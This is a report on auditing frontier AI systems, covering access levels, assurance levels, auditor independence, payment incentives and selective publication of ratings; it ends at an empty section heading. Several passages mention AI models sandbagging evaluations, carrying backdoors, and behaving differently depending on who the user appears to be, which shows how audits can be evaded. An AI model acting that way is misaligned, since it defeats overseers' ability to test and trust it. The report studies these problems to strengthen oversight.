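# Audits of frontier AI systems: design, incentives and disclosure

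## What an audit of a frontier AI system is

An audit of a frontier AI system is a structured examination of the system or its developer against stated claims or standards, ending in a reasoned conclusion. A frontier system is a general-purpose AI model, together with the software around it, whose capability is at or near the highest available at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop these systems. In an internal audit, people inside the developer examine work they did not do and report to its board or top management. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an organisation that neither built the system nor buys it.

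Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have signed an accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each has promised to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by 31 December 2026. There is much less agreement on what the auditor should do. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field had no standard for a rigorous audit. People use the word "audit" for exercises that differ greatly in what they can establish.

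### Four kinds of examination

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four related terms. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation operating it. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. An assessment involves evaluation, verification or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can rely on its finding that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards.

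The narrowest exercise called an audit is a model evaluation, in which testers give the model tasks, often dangerous ones, and score its responses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, run such tests before models are released, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The results apply only to the model as tested. They may no longer hold if the developer later connects the model to a new tool or loosens a filter, and they never covered a riskier version running only inside the company.

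A review of a risk report starts from a document instead. The developer writes an argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose, and the reviewer looks for gaps in the reasoning and for claims that the evidence doesn't adequately support. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk this way. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so the rating is not disinterested. A reviewer can go well beyond the document by asking for more, but the developer has chosen the starting point.

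An audit of the whole organisation would cover all the company's models, including those it uses only internally, along with its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions about safety. There is no completed example, and Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not exist as of December 2025. Their example of a finding it might contain is that the auditor has independently reproduced the company's internal capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure. The arrangements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 come closer than earlier ones, but each outside group examines only part of the company, and nobody has the job of combining their work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, while METR examines alignment and monitoring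 around the company's largest reinforcement-learning run.

In certification, a certifier checks a product or an organisation against a fixed standard and grants or withholds a mark that buyers can recognise without reading anything. The standard example from outside AI is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products. Companies volunteer and pay for its tests because buyers avoid goods that lack a trusted mark. Certifying AI is difficult because it requires a standard worth certifying against and someone to vouch for the certifier. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) discusses who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

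### Who wants what from an audit

The developer is the auditee, the company being audited, and its aims partly conflict. It wants to learn about faults before they cause expensive incidents. It also wants something to show hesitant corporate customers, government buyers and perhaps one day a court, all of which Brundage and colleagues list among the benefits. But it wants to launch on time too, and they describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to avoid delaying a launch.

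A board of directors depends on managers for most of what it knows about the company, so an audit is valuable to the board because it provides information that doesn't come through them. Under the White House accord, the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Internal auditors can provide the board with this separate information. They know the company and can see material that it would hesitate to show an outsider, but the company also pays their salaries, and they need a way to report to the board that the research teams cannot block.

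Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research want access, time and the freedom to publish their findings. Developers control that access and sometimes fund the evaluations, which Brundage and colleagues flag as a potential conflict of interest.

Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI have a different role from regulators. They test models and build public expertise, but they do not license anyone to release a model. Their tests mainly give them early knowledge of dangerous capabilities. A regulator needs findings it can act on, so they must be tied to a standard, comparable between companies, and signed by an auditor who faces consequences for negligence. Brundage and colleagues would leave most auditing to private organisations because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts. Under their proposal, governments would set the minimum requirements and supervise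 the auditors.

Insurers, investors and business customers also have money at stake. Some insurers exclude AI harms from their policies altogether and would want standardised data on risk before covering them. Investors and business customers have the same problem as used-car buyers, who can't easily tell good cars from bad ones. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less, and outsiders can't see the difference. A credible audit would let them tell the two apart.

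The public bears much of the risk but has the least information, and it may want a different kind of audit from the one the industry proposes. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a paper that Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, co-wrote in September. Bogen and her co-authors observe that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk, which may leave out harms to civil rights and liberties. For example, an audit could test thoroughly for biological weapons risk and still not help someone whom a model has treated unfairly.

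### What the auditor gets to see

With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while handling an input. Many real arrangements fall between the two. An auditor might see the model's written-out reasoning, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, without seeing the weights.

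The difference between black-box and white-box access matters because the outputs an auditor sees are only a sample of the model's behaviour. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. With black-box access, the auditor can phrase the request in many ways and count the refusals. White-box access also lets the auditor train the refusals away and see what the model can do without them, which is closer to the situation after a theft of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Bucknall, Chan and others, 2024) lists stronger attacks, more thorough interpretation of the model and this kind of further training as the gains from white-box access. It adds a category called outside-the-box access, which covers the code, training data, documentation and internal test results. An auditor who has read the developer's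 own tests can better choose which new ones to run.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Black-box access lets the auditor choose new inputs and collect evidence about the specific system instead of relying only on descriptions of it. The paper also includes the training procedure and source code in "white-box" access, while Bucknall and Chan do not. The statement that an auditor "had white-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the auditor received.

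Later evidence weakens the paper's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, as Krywko notes, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. In newer models, the reasoning no longer shows that the model has recognised the user. An auditor who sees only outputs can do little to guard against this.

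Auditors also need access to people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because an auditor primarily needs people to talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint that OpenAI's new outside assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with staff it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

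Developers cannot simply publish all of this for anyone to check, because some of it is unsafe to release and some is a trade secret or personal data protected by privacy law. A detailed account of how a safeguard works would help anyone trying to break it, and published weights cannot be taken back. Readers of a developer's own report also cannot tell whether the developer softened or omitted a bad result, and they cannot test a model that exists only inside the company. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone cannot support well-founded trust, and that someone independent has to examine the confidential material.

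The drawback of confidential inspection is that the public has to trust the inspector. Transparency therefore still has a role, though a smaller one. Bucknall and Chan argue that nobody can interpret an audit's result properly without knowing what access the auditor had and which methods they used. A developer can usually disclose both without revealing its secrets.

### Detecting, reporting, publishing

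Accounting researchers have spent decades on the question of what makes an audit good. One of the two definitions they cite most comes from DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*. Audit quality, as Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote her, is the joint probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. With "fault" in place of "breach", this is a product:

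P(detect and report) = P(detect) × P(report, once detected)

Under this definition, audit quality is zero if a skilled auditor reports nothing or an honest one finds nothing. The definition refers to the market because outsiders cannot observe the probability that an auditor will find a problem or the probability that they will report it, and have to guess both.

*Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) presents DeAngelo's definition alongside one by DeFond and Zhang, in which higher audit quality means greater assurance that the client's financial reporting is itself of high quality. It also cites a survey in which individual investors associated a good audit with a competent auditor, while audit professionals associated it with compliance with auditing standards. The professionals' view is hard to apply to frontier AI as long as no agreed standard exists. DeAngelo's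 definition can still be used, because it requires only faults and someone who might find and report them.

For AI audits, this report adds a third factor to DeAngelo's two: the probability that a fault becomes public once the auditor has reported it. A listed company publishes the auditor's opinion with its accounts, so in a financial audit reporting and publishing are nearly the same act. But an AI auditor may describe a fault in full to the developer's executives and board while the public receives a summary or a redacted version.

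The following numbers are invented. Suppose an auditor has a 0.6 probability of detecting a serious fault, a 0.5 probability of reporting a fault it has detected, and a 0.7 probability that its report reaches the public. The public would learn of about one serious fault in five (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21). Each of the other rows raises only one of these probabilities to 0.9.

| Invented case | Detect | Report | Publish | Public learns |
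|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Better detection only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.315 |
| More reliable reporting only | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.378 |
| Freer publication only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

With detection at 0.9, the auditor misses only one fault in ten, but more than two-thirds of the faults still never become public. Even perfect detection would raise the result only to 0.35, because the other two factors limit it.

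Each factor depends on different things. Detection depends on access and skill, and skill is scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Reporting depends on incentives, above all what the auditor stands to lose by annoying the client. DeAngelo argued that large audit firms are more independent because they have more other clients to lose if someone catches them covering up for one. Simunic and Stein objected that she linked those stakes only very vaguely to the chance of discovering a breach, which is one reason to keep detection and reporting separate. The third factor depends on the publication terms, the part of the contract that settles what the auditor may publish and what the developer may redact.

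Improving one factor can also weaken another. An evaluator who works inside the developer will probably detect more, but Chiodo worries that Friday night drinks with the staff will make the evaluator almost friends with the people under examination. That could make the evaluator less likely to report problems. Similarly, giving evaluators more freedom to publish could make a nervous developer less willing to open its files.

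The product also doesn't account for false alarms or repairs. In the hypothetical starting case, the developer learns of 30 of every 100 faults and the public learns of 21, so the developer could fix some faults that nobody outside ever hears about. It could also leave a published fault unfixed. Broadband Breakfast quotes Bogen as saying that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools". It is still unclear whether Congress will pair audits with mandatory fixes.

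## Proposals for access, scope and levels of assurance

In a January 2026 paper, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of third-party audits for frontier developers, with four levels of confidence that an auditor could attach to a conclusion. The paper came out alongside the launch of AVERI, an institute that Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, set up to promote such audits. AVERI doesn't intend to become an auditor itself, although Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it was planning some pilots. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account, so some of the people who designed the system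 would gain from demand for it.

The paper, like the proposals before and after it, sets out what an auditor would need in order to support a given conclusion. None of them reports a trial in which auditors with more access caught more faults at a real company, so they don't show that audits work.

### What auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at four kinds of risk. Misuse is deliberate harm by a user, such as a cyberattack or fraud. Unintended behaviour covers accidents and loss of control, such as a system permanently deleting critical files that nobody wanted deleted. Information security covers the theft of model weights or customer data, and sabotage of the models. The fourth, "emergent social phenomena", covers harms that arise from people's interactions with a system, such as emotional dependence.

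They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. It covered all of them except those that didn't involve frontier systems or did no very significant harm. This is a fairly weak test, because the database holds incidents that somebody noticed and reported, while an audit should find problems that outsiders haven't noticed. Because of the exception for lesser harms, the complaint by Bogen and her co-authors about civil rights may also still apply. The paper counts biased outputs as unintended behaviour only if they are serious enough to risk large-scale harm. It deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing analytical skills because they rely on AI.

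For each category, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Verification alone has little value if a company makes only trivial claims, such as the paper's example, "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

The case for auditing the whole organisation rests on abstraction errors, the paper's term for examining part of a company correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion about the company's overall risk. The simplest example is auditing the flagship product while a research model with broader permissions runs elsewhere in the company. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in one chat but help with it when software splits the task into a chain of innocent-looking steps. An auditor can also overestimate the risk, since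 a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

A security audit can also mislead if its scope is too narrow. A company might guard its public interface well but store its model weights carelessly. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without any of the interface's protections, so a favorable report on the interface would provide little information about the larger danger. At least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen.

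To avoid these errors, the auditor would examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Training a model takes many chips for a long time, so an unannounced training run is hard to hide from someone who can see how the company uses its chips. The auditor would examine governance to judge how far to trust the other evidence, for example by finding out who wrote a safety document and what they stood to gain from it.

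Even this broad scope leaves out what the people involved understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that nobody had proposed auditing this. An auditor can confirm that a manager signed off a release without learning whether the manager understood the system.

### The four assurance levels

Accountants already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) extend the idea. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe. The main difference is between the second and third levels. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate deception, which AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch.

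| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
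| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has a wholly new way to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

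Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 one $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties and is intended for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

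The authors acknowledge that some other professions wouldn't call the lowest level an audit, but they include it because it still provides more evidence than a company's own word.

AAL-2 may be further off than the table suggests. The paper assigns it to accredited evaluation organisations, but elsewhere recommends creating an accreditation programme. It also calls for a lead auditor to coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. OpenAI's recent arrangement with several outside groups includes specialists but no lead auditor.

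### One safety claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that no model it runs, for customers or only for its staff, can reliably help someone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. The developer is invented, but the methods at each level come from the paper.

At AAL-1, the auditors spend three weeks querying the flagship model. They switch off its filters, read its reasoning and give it cyber tasks that the company has never seen. If the model fails these tasks, they can report that, in three weeks and with this access, they found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This finding covers only one system, and a more persistent tester might have elicited an ability that they missed. The auditors also have only the company's word that customers will get the same model.

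An AAL-2 audit takes months. The auditors re-run a sample of the company's own cyber tests to check whether it reported only the flattering results. They use partial access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They also take a statistical signature of the model's behaviour and compare it with that of the model customers use. They use interviews and release records to check whether staff followed the company's safety procedure. The auditors can then support the claim for the systems they sampled, but a research model outside the sample could still make it false.

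AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors can check the words "no model it runs". They have full access to every model the company has disclosed, and they use compute accounting to look for others. They add up the computing power used by all documented work and compare the total with what the company's chips could have supplied. If the chips could have supplied 100 units over a year and the documented work used 97, any undisclosed training used at most 3. The auditors can say that no hidden training run exceeded an agreed size, provided nobody has tampered with the logs.

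At AAL-4, auditors no longer assume that the company is honest. They take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering, visit without warning, and offer bounties to employees who reveal unaccounted-for computing. Separate teams try to fool the monitoring. These checks matter for the cyber claim because a small training run, which is easier to hide, can be enough to remove a model's refusals. A favourable conclusion would hold even if the company had tried hard to cheat, unless it used a method that the designers of the checks had not imagined.

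After the first of these exercises, a company could truthfully announce that outside auditors had examined its cyber claim. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every report to state its assurance level, what it left out, and why.

### Keeping the conclusion valid and the auditor independent

An audit conclusion also needs a rule for when it expires. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the certification would lapse automatically pending review. In the cyber example, giving the model a new tool for scanning networks should immediately suspend the AAL-1 conclusion.

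The paper proposes auditing different parts of a company on different schedules because they change at different speeds. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would prompt its own review, and automated monitoring would track the settings and behaviour that can change from day to day. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but AI auditors have not agreed on any. A threshold set too low would leave the certificate suspended most of the time, while one set too high would keep it valid after the system had materially changed.

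Independence raises similar practical problems. Under the paper's proposals, lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit. Other team members could if they disclosed it, because so many experts hold such shares that a complete ban might leave too few auditors. The paper also calls for waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers, and for a strict separation between auditing and consulting. In other industries, a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees counts as a threat to its independence. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. A higher limit would relax the rule in a market where each client matters a great deal. The paper favours payment that doesn't come directly from the audited company and would require this at AAL-3.

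Auditors would also need the power to choose their own measures and to widen their inquiry if they found cause for concern. If a company refused access without a good reason, they would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and the record would include its objections and the auditors' answers.

To oversee the auditors, the paper proposes a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, the US audit overseer. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the non-profit would accredit auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. It might also ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. Several governments could appoint and remove board members so that no single government controlled it, and people from outside both the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation. *Comprehension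 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes an alternative proposed by Hadfield and Clark, in which governments license private regulators and require each developer to have one of them verify its compliance.

### How much access, and for how long

The argument that auditors need more than queries and answers goes back to a 2024 paper led by Stephen Casper and Carson Ezell, with Bucknall and Chan among its authors. They argued that a black-box search depends on which inputs the auditor thinks of, so it can easily miss a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. An auditor with black-box access also can't study the parts of a system separately. They can't tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it, which matters if someone later removes the filter. A developer who knows the test questions could also correct the answers to them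 without fixing the underlying fault.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a scheme for describing what an evaluator receives, with access to the model, information about it and time as separate quantities. The scheme starts from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, developers of models that could pose systemic risks should give outside evaluators free access for testing (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). The code says this access must be "appropriate" but does not define the term in detail.

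Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. At AL1, evaluators get black-box access, including to versions without refusal training, plus basic information and at least 20 business days. AL2 adds grey-box access (a limited view of the model's workings). Evaluators can train the model further on their own data, see its next-word probabilities and read how the company conducted its own tests. AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and more than 20 days. Charnock and colleagues thought companies could clearly provide AL2. They believed that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, but they relied on public information and could have missed private arrangements.

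Time was already short at the lowest level of assurance, where outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less. Extra documents are of limited use when nobody has time to read them properly, but deeper model access can make up for some of the lost time. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers still has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37), and needs about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator who can see the next-word probabilities can instead calculate how likely the answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. This helps only with answers the evaluator has thought to check, and it won't reveal an unknown backdoor.

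The AL and AAL scales measure different things, despite their similar names. AL describes what an evaluator receives for testing one model's dangerous capabilities. AAL describes how far a reader can trust a conclusion, which at the higher levels concerns the whole company. An evaluator could have AL3 access to a single model and learn nothing about the company's other models. Papers also differ in how they use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box. Brundage and colleagues list next-word scores with the black-box access of AAL-1, whereas Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also class further training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, but Bucknall and Chan put it close to white-box.

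### The developers' version

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) takes a narrower view. The Forum is an industry body, and its report describes practices that its member companies use or have considered. Outsiders might confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests, asking whether those tests measure the right thing, or following the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. They might also test the model with their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards, or supply expertise or extra staff for the developer's internal testing.

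That third role is useful, but it isn't auditing. A biologist who helped design a company's weapons tests shouldn't later certify that the tests are sound. Brundage and colleagues propose separating auditing from consulting, which would prevent this.

The larger difference is over who decides the timing and depth of an assessment. The Frontier Model Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and leaves both choices to the developer. It would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and it does not cover broader auditing. Giving assessors the minimum is reasonable if they have chosen the question and can say what answering it requires, but much less so if the developer decides both the question and the information needed. For instance, the Forum suggests that light confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous capability threshold, but the developer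 establishes that distance with the same tests that the assessor is supposed to check.

There is less disagreement about methods. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that documents show how a company meant its safeguards to work, but that reviewers who read only documents can't see how the safeguards perform under stress. It also says results are hard to compare without technical standards. Both points support the more ambitious proposals, although the Forum doesn't go as far itself.

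### Security and trade secrets

Deep access gives an auditor knowledge and tools that could be stolen or misused. Someone who spends a month breaking a company's filters learns how to get past them, and a version of the model without refusals could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a real attack. The next-word probabilities that make tests more precise can also reveal parts of a model's design. Even an honest auditor with several clients may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a trade-off familiar from arms control, where the facts that would reassure an outsider are often ones a country needs to keep secret.

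The usual proposal is to let auditors use sensitive material without taking it away. Bucknall and Chan describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on a model through an interface but can't copy its parameters. Charnock and colleagues propose temporary accounts, logs of every file an evaluator opens and supervised reading rooms on the company's premises. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would give an advantage.

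These measures protect well against the theft of weights but less well against auditors revealing what they remember, for which the proposals rely on vetting, confidentiality agreements and penalties. The more technical solutions are also immature. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on evaluations inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that keep each side's data hidden from the other. These evaluations have so far used only small models that weren't in production.

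Companies often volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires, but they have mostly granted limited access. Charnock and colleagues cite these voluntary assessments to suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the costs, which doesn't follow, because agreeing to limited access is weak evidence of whether companies would find deep access worthwhile. A better argument is that companies in other industries already show their secrets to auditors and inspectors under similar controls. This precedent makes secure access to documents and staff look achievable now, but white-box access to the largest models remains unproven.

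### The risk of checklists

A standard makes it harder for a company to seek out an auditor who asks easy questions, but the company can still learn to satisfy the standard without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues raise this problem and connect it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The problem is worse in AI because a standard can take years to revise, while the models change within months.

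Their solution is to fix the goals and leave the methods open. A standard might require auditors to establish whether a model can help with cyberattacks when they try hard to elicit that ability, but it would not specify the tests. Auditors would keep some questions private and hide markers in their test data so they could later tell whether a company had trained on it. They would also keep time for unstructured attacks, which can reveal failures nobody had thought to list.

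Auditors who are free to choose their methods may reach different conclusions about the same model, and a company can then prefer the more lenient auditor. The proposed overseer is supposed to prevent this by inspecting audits and repeating some of them, but giving it real powers would probably require new laws. Until then, Brundage and colleagues would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, and on published checks of whether auditors agree when they see the same evidence. Agreement is an imperfect sign of quality because two auditors can miss the same fault.

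Companies could also come to treat the assurance levels as a target. The levels specify weeks of work, kinds of access and documents to read, and a company can supply all of these without making the auditor more likely to find a serious fault. In DeAngelo's terms, the levels describe the effort that goes into detection, but nobody has measured the probability of detection at each level. The paper's research agenda includes having independent teams build hidden systems and try to get them past the monitoring. Counting how many the auditors catch at each level would be one way to start estimating that probability.

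## Who pays the auditor: models and field experiments

In most audit markets, the audited company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next time. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of. The reforms after Enron's collapse left this arrangement in place.

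Payment mainly affects the second factor in DeAngelo's definition, the probability that an auditor reports a fault it has found. It can also affect detection, because an auditor that expects to lose money if it finds a fault has less reason to look for one.

### What an honest report costs the auditor

In an example with invented figures, an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer. It finds a serious fault and believes that reporting it carries a 50 per cent risk of losing the client for good. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, $1 million a year for ever is worth $10 million today ($1 million ÷ 0.10), so an honest report costs the auditor $5 million on average (0.5 × $10 million).

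Staying silent keeps the client, but there is a 5 per cent chance that someone exposes the cover-up. An auditor who cares only about money will report the fault if

chance of exposure × penalty > chance of losing the client × yearly margin ÷ discount rate

With these figures, 0.05 × penalty must exceed $5 million, so the penalty must exceed $100 million. A small evaluation firm would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so a larger fine wouldn't deter it any more. The other terms are easier to change. If the chance of exposure rose to 20 per cent, a penalty of $25 million would be enough. If the chance of losing the client fell to 10 per cent instead, $20 million would be enough.

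The penalty can include lost business as well as fines, as in DeAngelo's argument about large audit firms. Suppose the auditor would lose every client if exposed, and each is worth the same $10 million. It would then need more than ten clients for the threat to outweigh the $5 million. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so an auditor working solely for them could not reach that number. A general audit firm could, provided its clients in other industries cared about a cover-up in AI.

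Many auditors would report the fault anyway, out of conscience or professional pride. But auditors can also be biased without deciding to hide anything, and a penalty does little about a bias they haven't noticed. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others arguing that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that giving evaluators desks inside an AI company was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

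### Why harsher punishment can backfire

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, studied a model with shareholders, a manager who knows things they don't, and an auditor. The audit is imperfect, which leaves room for the manager and the auditor to collude. In the model, punishing a dishonest manager as harshly as possible is not the best policy, even when there is no limit on punishments, because a larger penalty lets the manager offer a larger bribe. To use invented figures, a manager who faces a $2 million penalty would pay up to $2 million for the auditor's silence, so the shareholders have to make honesty worth more than that to the auditor. If they raise the penalty to $10 million, the manager can offer five times as much, and preventing collusion costs the shareholders more.

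A bribe to an auditor can be legal and even implicit. From an AI company, it could be next year's contract, early access to a new model or the prospect of a job.

Kofman and Lawarree also distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. They find that the best contract may combine internal audits with random external ones. Suppose an external audit costs $1 million and follows one model release in five, chosen at random. The average cost is $200,000 per release, and the manager can never be sure that bribing the internal auditor will work. In the first example, such random checks raise the chance of exposure.

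Both descriptions are simplifications. Internal auditors draw salaries, and an external AI evaluator who needs the developer's goodwill may resemble the model's internal auditor more than its external one. The result depends on having someone the manager cannot influence, and hiring from outside doesn't guarantee that. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) reached a bleaker conclusion in a related model where nobody can commit in advance to carrying out audits. If an auditor's independence is easy enough to compromise, the auditor can be useless, and even very stiff sanctions on fraud don't make auditing worthwhile. This is a reason to make auditors harder to influence before relying on larger fines.

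### Publishing the best of three honest assessments

A company can also obtain a misleading result without influencing anyone. In this second illustration, it commissions three assessments of how well its safeguards work. The assessors are unbiased, and their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve. If the company publishes only the highest score, that score will exceed the truth by about 0.85 standard deviations on average (exactly 3 ÷ 2√π).

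Suppose a company commissions three independent assessments and publishes only the highest score. If the true score is 70 out of 100 and the standard deviation of the errors is 10, the published score will average about 78.5. It will be too high seven times in eight, because it falls below the true score only when all three assessors err downwards. Paying the assessors from public money wouldn't help, since none of them did anything wrong. Readers could correct for the bias by subtracting 8.5 points, but only if they knew there had been three assessments. Requiring companies to register each assessment before the result is known would tell readers how many there were.

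Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp built a theory of inflated credit ratings on this effect in 2009. Banks and other issuers had been paying for ratings of their own assets since the 1970s, but serious inflation appeared only shortly before the financial crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute this timing to assets becoming more complex. Agencies gave nearly identical ratings to simple assets, so an issuer gained little by hiding a rating and did better to publish them all, because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. Ratings of complex assets varied more, and past a certain level of complexity it became more profitable to publish only the best one. An issuer could even gain by making an asset more complex, to get a wider range of ratings to choose from.

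In the invented example, the company would gain less than a point by choosing the best score if the scores had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 10. Assessments of frontier AI are probably closer to the complex assets, because evaluators have no agreed standard and their results depend on their methods, access and time.

Complexity alone cannot explain why the ratings were too high. Independent mistakes would have made some ratings too high and others too low, so either many agencies made the same mistake or something favoured high ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp think honest error, pressure from paying clients and selective publication all probably contributed. They warn that a conflict of interest over fees and the ability to shop for ratings can each produce bias on their own, so fixing only one is unlikely to be enough.

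Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies that give some evidence on how payment affects ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from one agency paid by issuers and another paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Differences between the companies can't explain this, because both agencies rated the same ones, but the agencies may have differed in ways besides payment. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within a single agency. The internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it in its ratings.

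### A trial with pollution auditors

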